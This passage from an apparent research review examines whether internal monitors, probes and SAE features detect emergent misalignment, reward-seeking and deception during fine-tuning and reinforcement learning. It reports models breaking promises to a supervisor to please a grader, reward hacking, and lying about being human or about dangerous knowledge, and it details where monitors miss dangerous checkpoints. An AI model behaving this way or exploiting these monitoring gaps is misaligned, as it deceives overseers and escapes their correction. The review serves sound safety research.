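The choice of traits seems to matter. Monitoring seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring seven random directions missed 43.9%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers sometimes moved the activations almost as far as the dangerous ones, but the original seven-trait monitor still mostly distinguished the two kinds of model.

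The comparison with SAE features is weaker. This SAE had only 256 features, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in each activation, so the result is little evidence about dictionaries with tens of thousands of features or more. The statistical model also had 256 inputs instead of seven, with only twelve training runs per language model to learn from.

The monitor transferred unevenly to new conditions:

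- **Full fine-tuning:** it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when applied unchanged to the same four models.
- **Larger models:** it worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but the version in the table missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen2.5 14B. Refitting it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%.
- **A misaligned start:** it failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting did not make it reliable.

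It also depends on including dangerous examples in the calibration data. The miss rate rose to 7.6% without the harmful-advice datasets, and to 68.0% when the extreme-sports data was also removed.

Because the seven directions are fixed, they don't need to be matched between checkpoints, as with a frozen dictionary. However, they only show when the model moved along them, not when a concept first formed.

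### Does the internal change come first?

An internal monitor is useful as an early warning only if it detects a problem before behavioural tests do. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, 24 of the test runs became dangerous. The monitor raised the alarm before the run crossed the behavioural threshold in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. This result doesn't rule out earlier internal signs, because the researchers fitted the monitor to predict misalignment at the current checkpoint. A fairer test would train it to predict behaviour several checkpoints later.

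OpenAI's persona study seems more encouraging. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature is therefore a more sensitive measure than the behavioural test. But each measurement comes from a separate model at the end of its own training, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature would rise earlier within one run.

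Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, compared when activations and outputs changed within each run. Their method describes the shape of a cloud of activations, such as its clusters and loops. Its "births" and "deaths" refer to the distance scales at which these features appear and disappear, not to training time. During fine-tuning of four models, the shape changed fastest at the same time as the outputs did or, in several cases, slightly earlier. Three of the models refused about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout. The timing is some evidence that internal change can precede a change in outputs, but a change in overall shape doesn't identify which concept changed.

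Other proposed early signs have been less reliable. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code predicted how far the model would later shift towards misaligned answers on each test question. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.80, but most of it reflected how easily the answers to each question shift under any training. Harmless educational code had a similar effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested an earlier claim that the LoRA weights change direction abruptly when misalignment appears. They saw an abrupt change in the first phase of training but not in later ones, and these signals did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

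There can also be very little time for a warning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved checkpoints every five steps during 40-step fine-tuning runs. On average, models had completed 93% of their learning on the narrow task before misalignment appeared, and the last safe checkpoints typically fell between steps 8 and 24.

#### A behavioural curve without an internal one

Reinforcement learning runs last longer, which should make the order of events easier to see. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured reward-seeking at four checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Reward-seeking is the tendency to do what the model believes its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward.

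In one experiment, copies of a checkpoint were trained on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse. The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would help them finish a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
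|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested all four checkpoints with harmless preferences about coding style. Averaged over 14 tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found none sufficient.

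This shows how behaviour changed over training, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure o3's internal features. They do describe probe results that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5. That model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and the distinction grew during training. Pushing its activations away from the representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Researchers would need to measure both behaviour and internal features on the same checkpoints to see which changes first.

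Internal monitors should also be compared with behavioural forecasts. Before a reinforcement learning run begins, *SimHack* (2026) predicts when the model will start reward hacking (exploiting flaws in its grader). It uses no probes or features, and its median error was 11.3% of the actual onset time.

No study covered here shows a specific deception or misalignment feature reliably changing before the matching behaviour within a single training run.

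### Following known concepts or searching for new ones

Most of this work starts with a named concept. Applying a probe or a set of trait directions at every checkpoint takes little compute, but a single name may cover several different things.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples of lying and tested them on four other kinds of lie in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the deeper of two layers, a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about what it was, for example by claiming to be human. When the model denied having dangerous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.13, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at the same depth, using activations from a follow-up question. The model's activations therefore carried information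 about every kind of lie, but one general probe did not reliably detect them all. In a separate test on Gemma 2, SAE features did about as well as ordinary activations.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) also identifies many deception-related features instead of one. The most frequent include "obscuring information" in layer 23, "secrets/confidentiality" in layer 8 and "hide / hidden" in layer 26. The list also contains "negation" and "data privacy", which often have nothing to do with deception. Finding when any one of these features formed would not show when the model acquired deception as a whole.

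Researchers can search for whatever changed in a model without first naming a concept. OpenAI's researchers tried this by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. However, someone would have had to read through that list and recognise that a sarcasm feature mattered. The researchers also did not know how well they could have tested the features' effects without knowing which behaviour to look for.

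A developer could combine the two approaches by running probes for known concepts at every checkpoint and searching for unnamed changes at the end of each stage, using steering to discard false positives. Features that pass could then be probed for in later runs. OpenAI's researchers caution that their case was easy because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was obvious. A full post-training run changes many more features, so the ones that matter could rank much lower.
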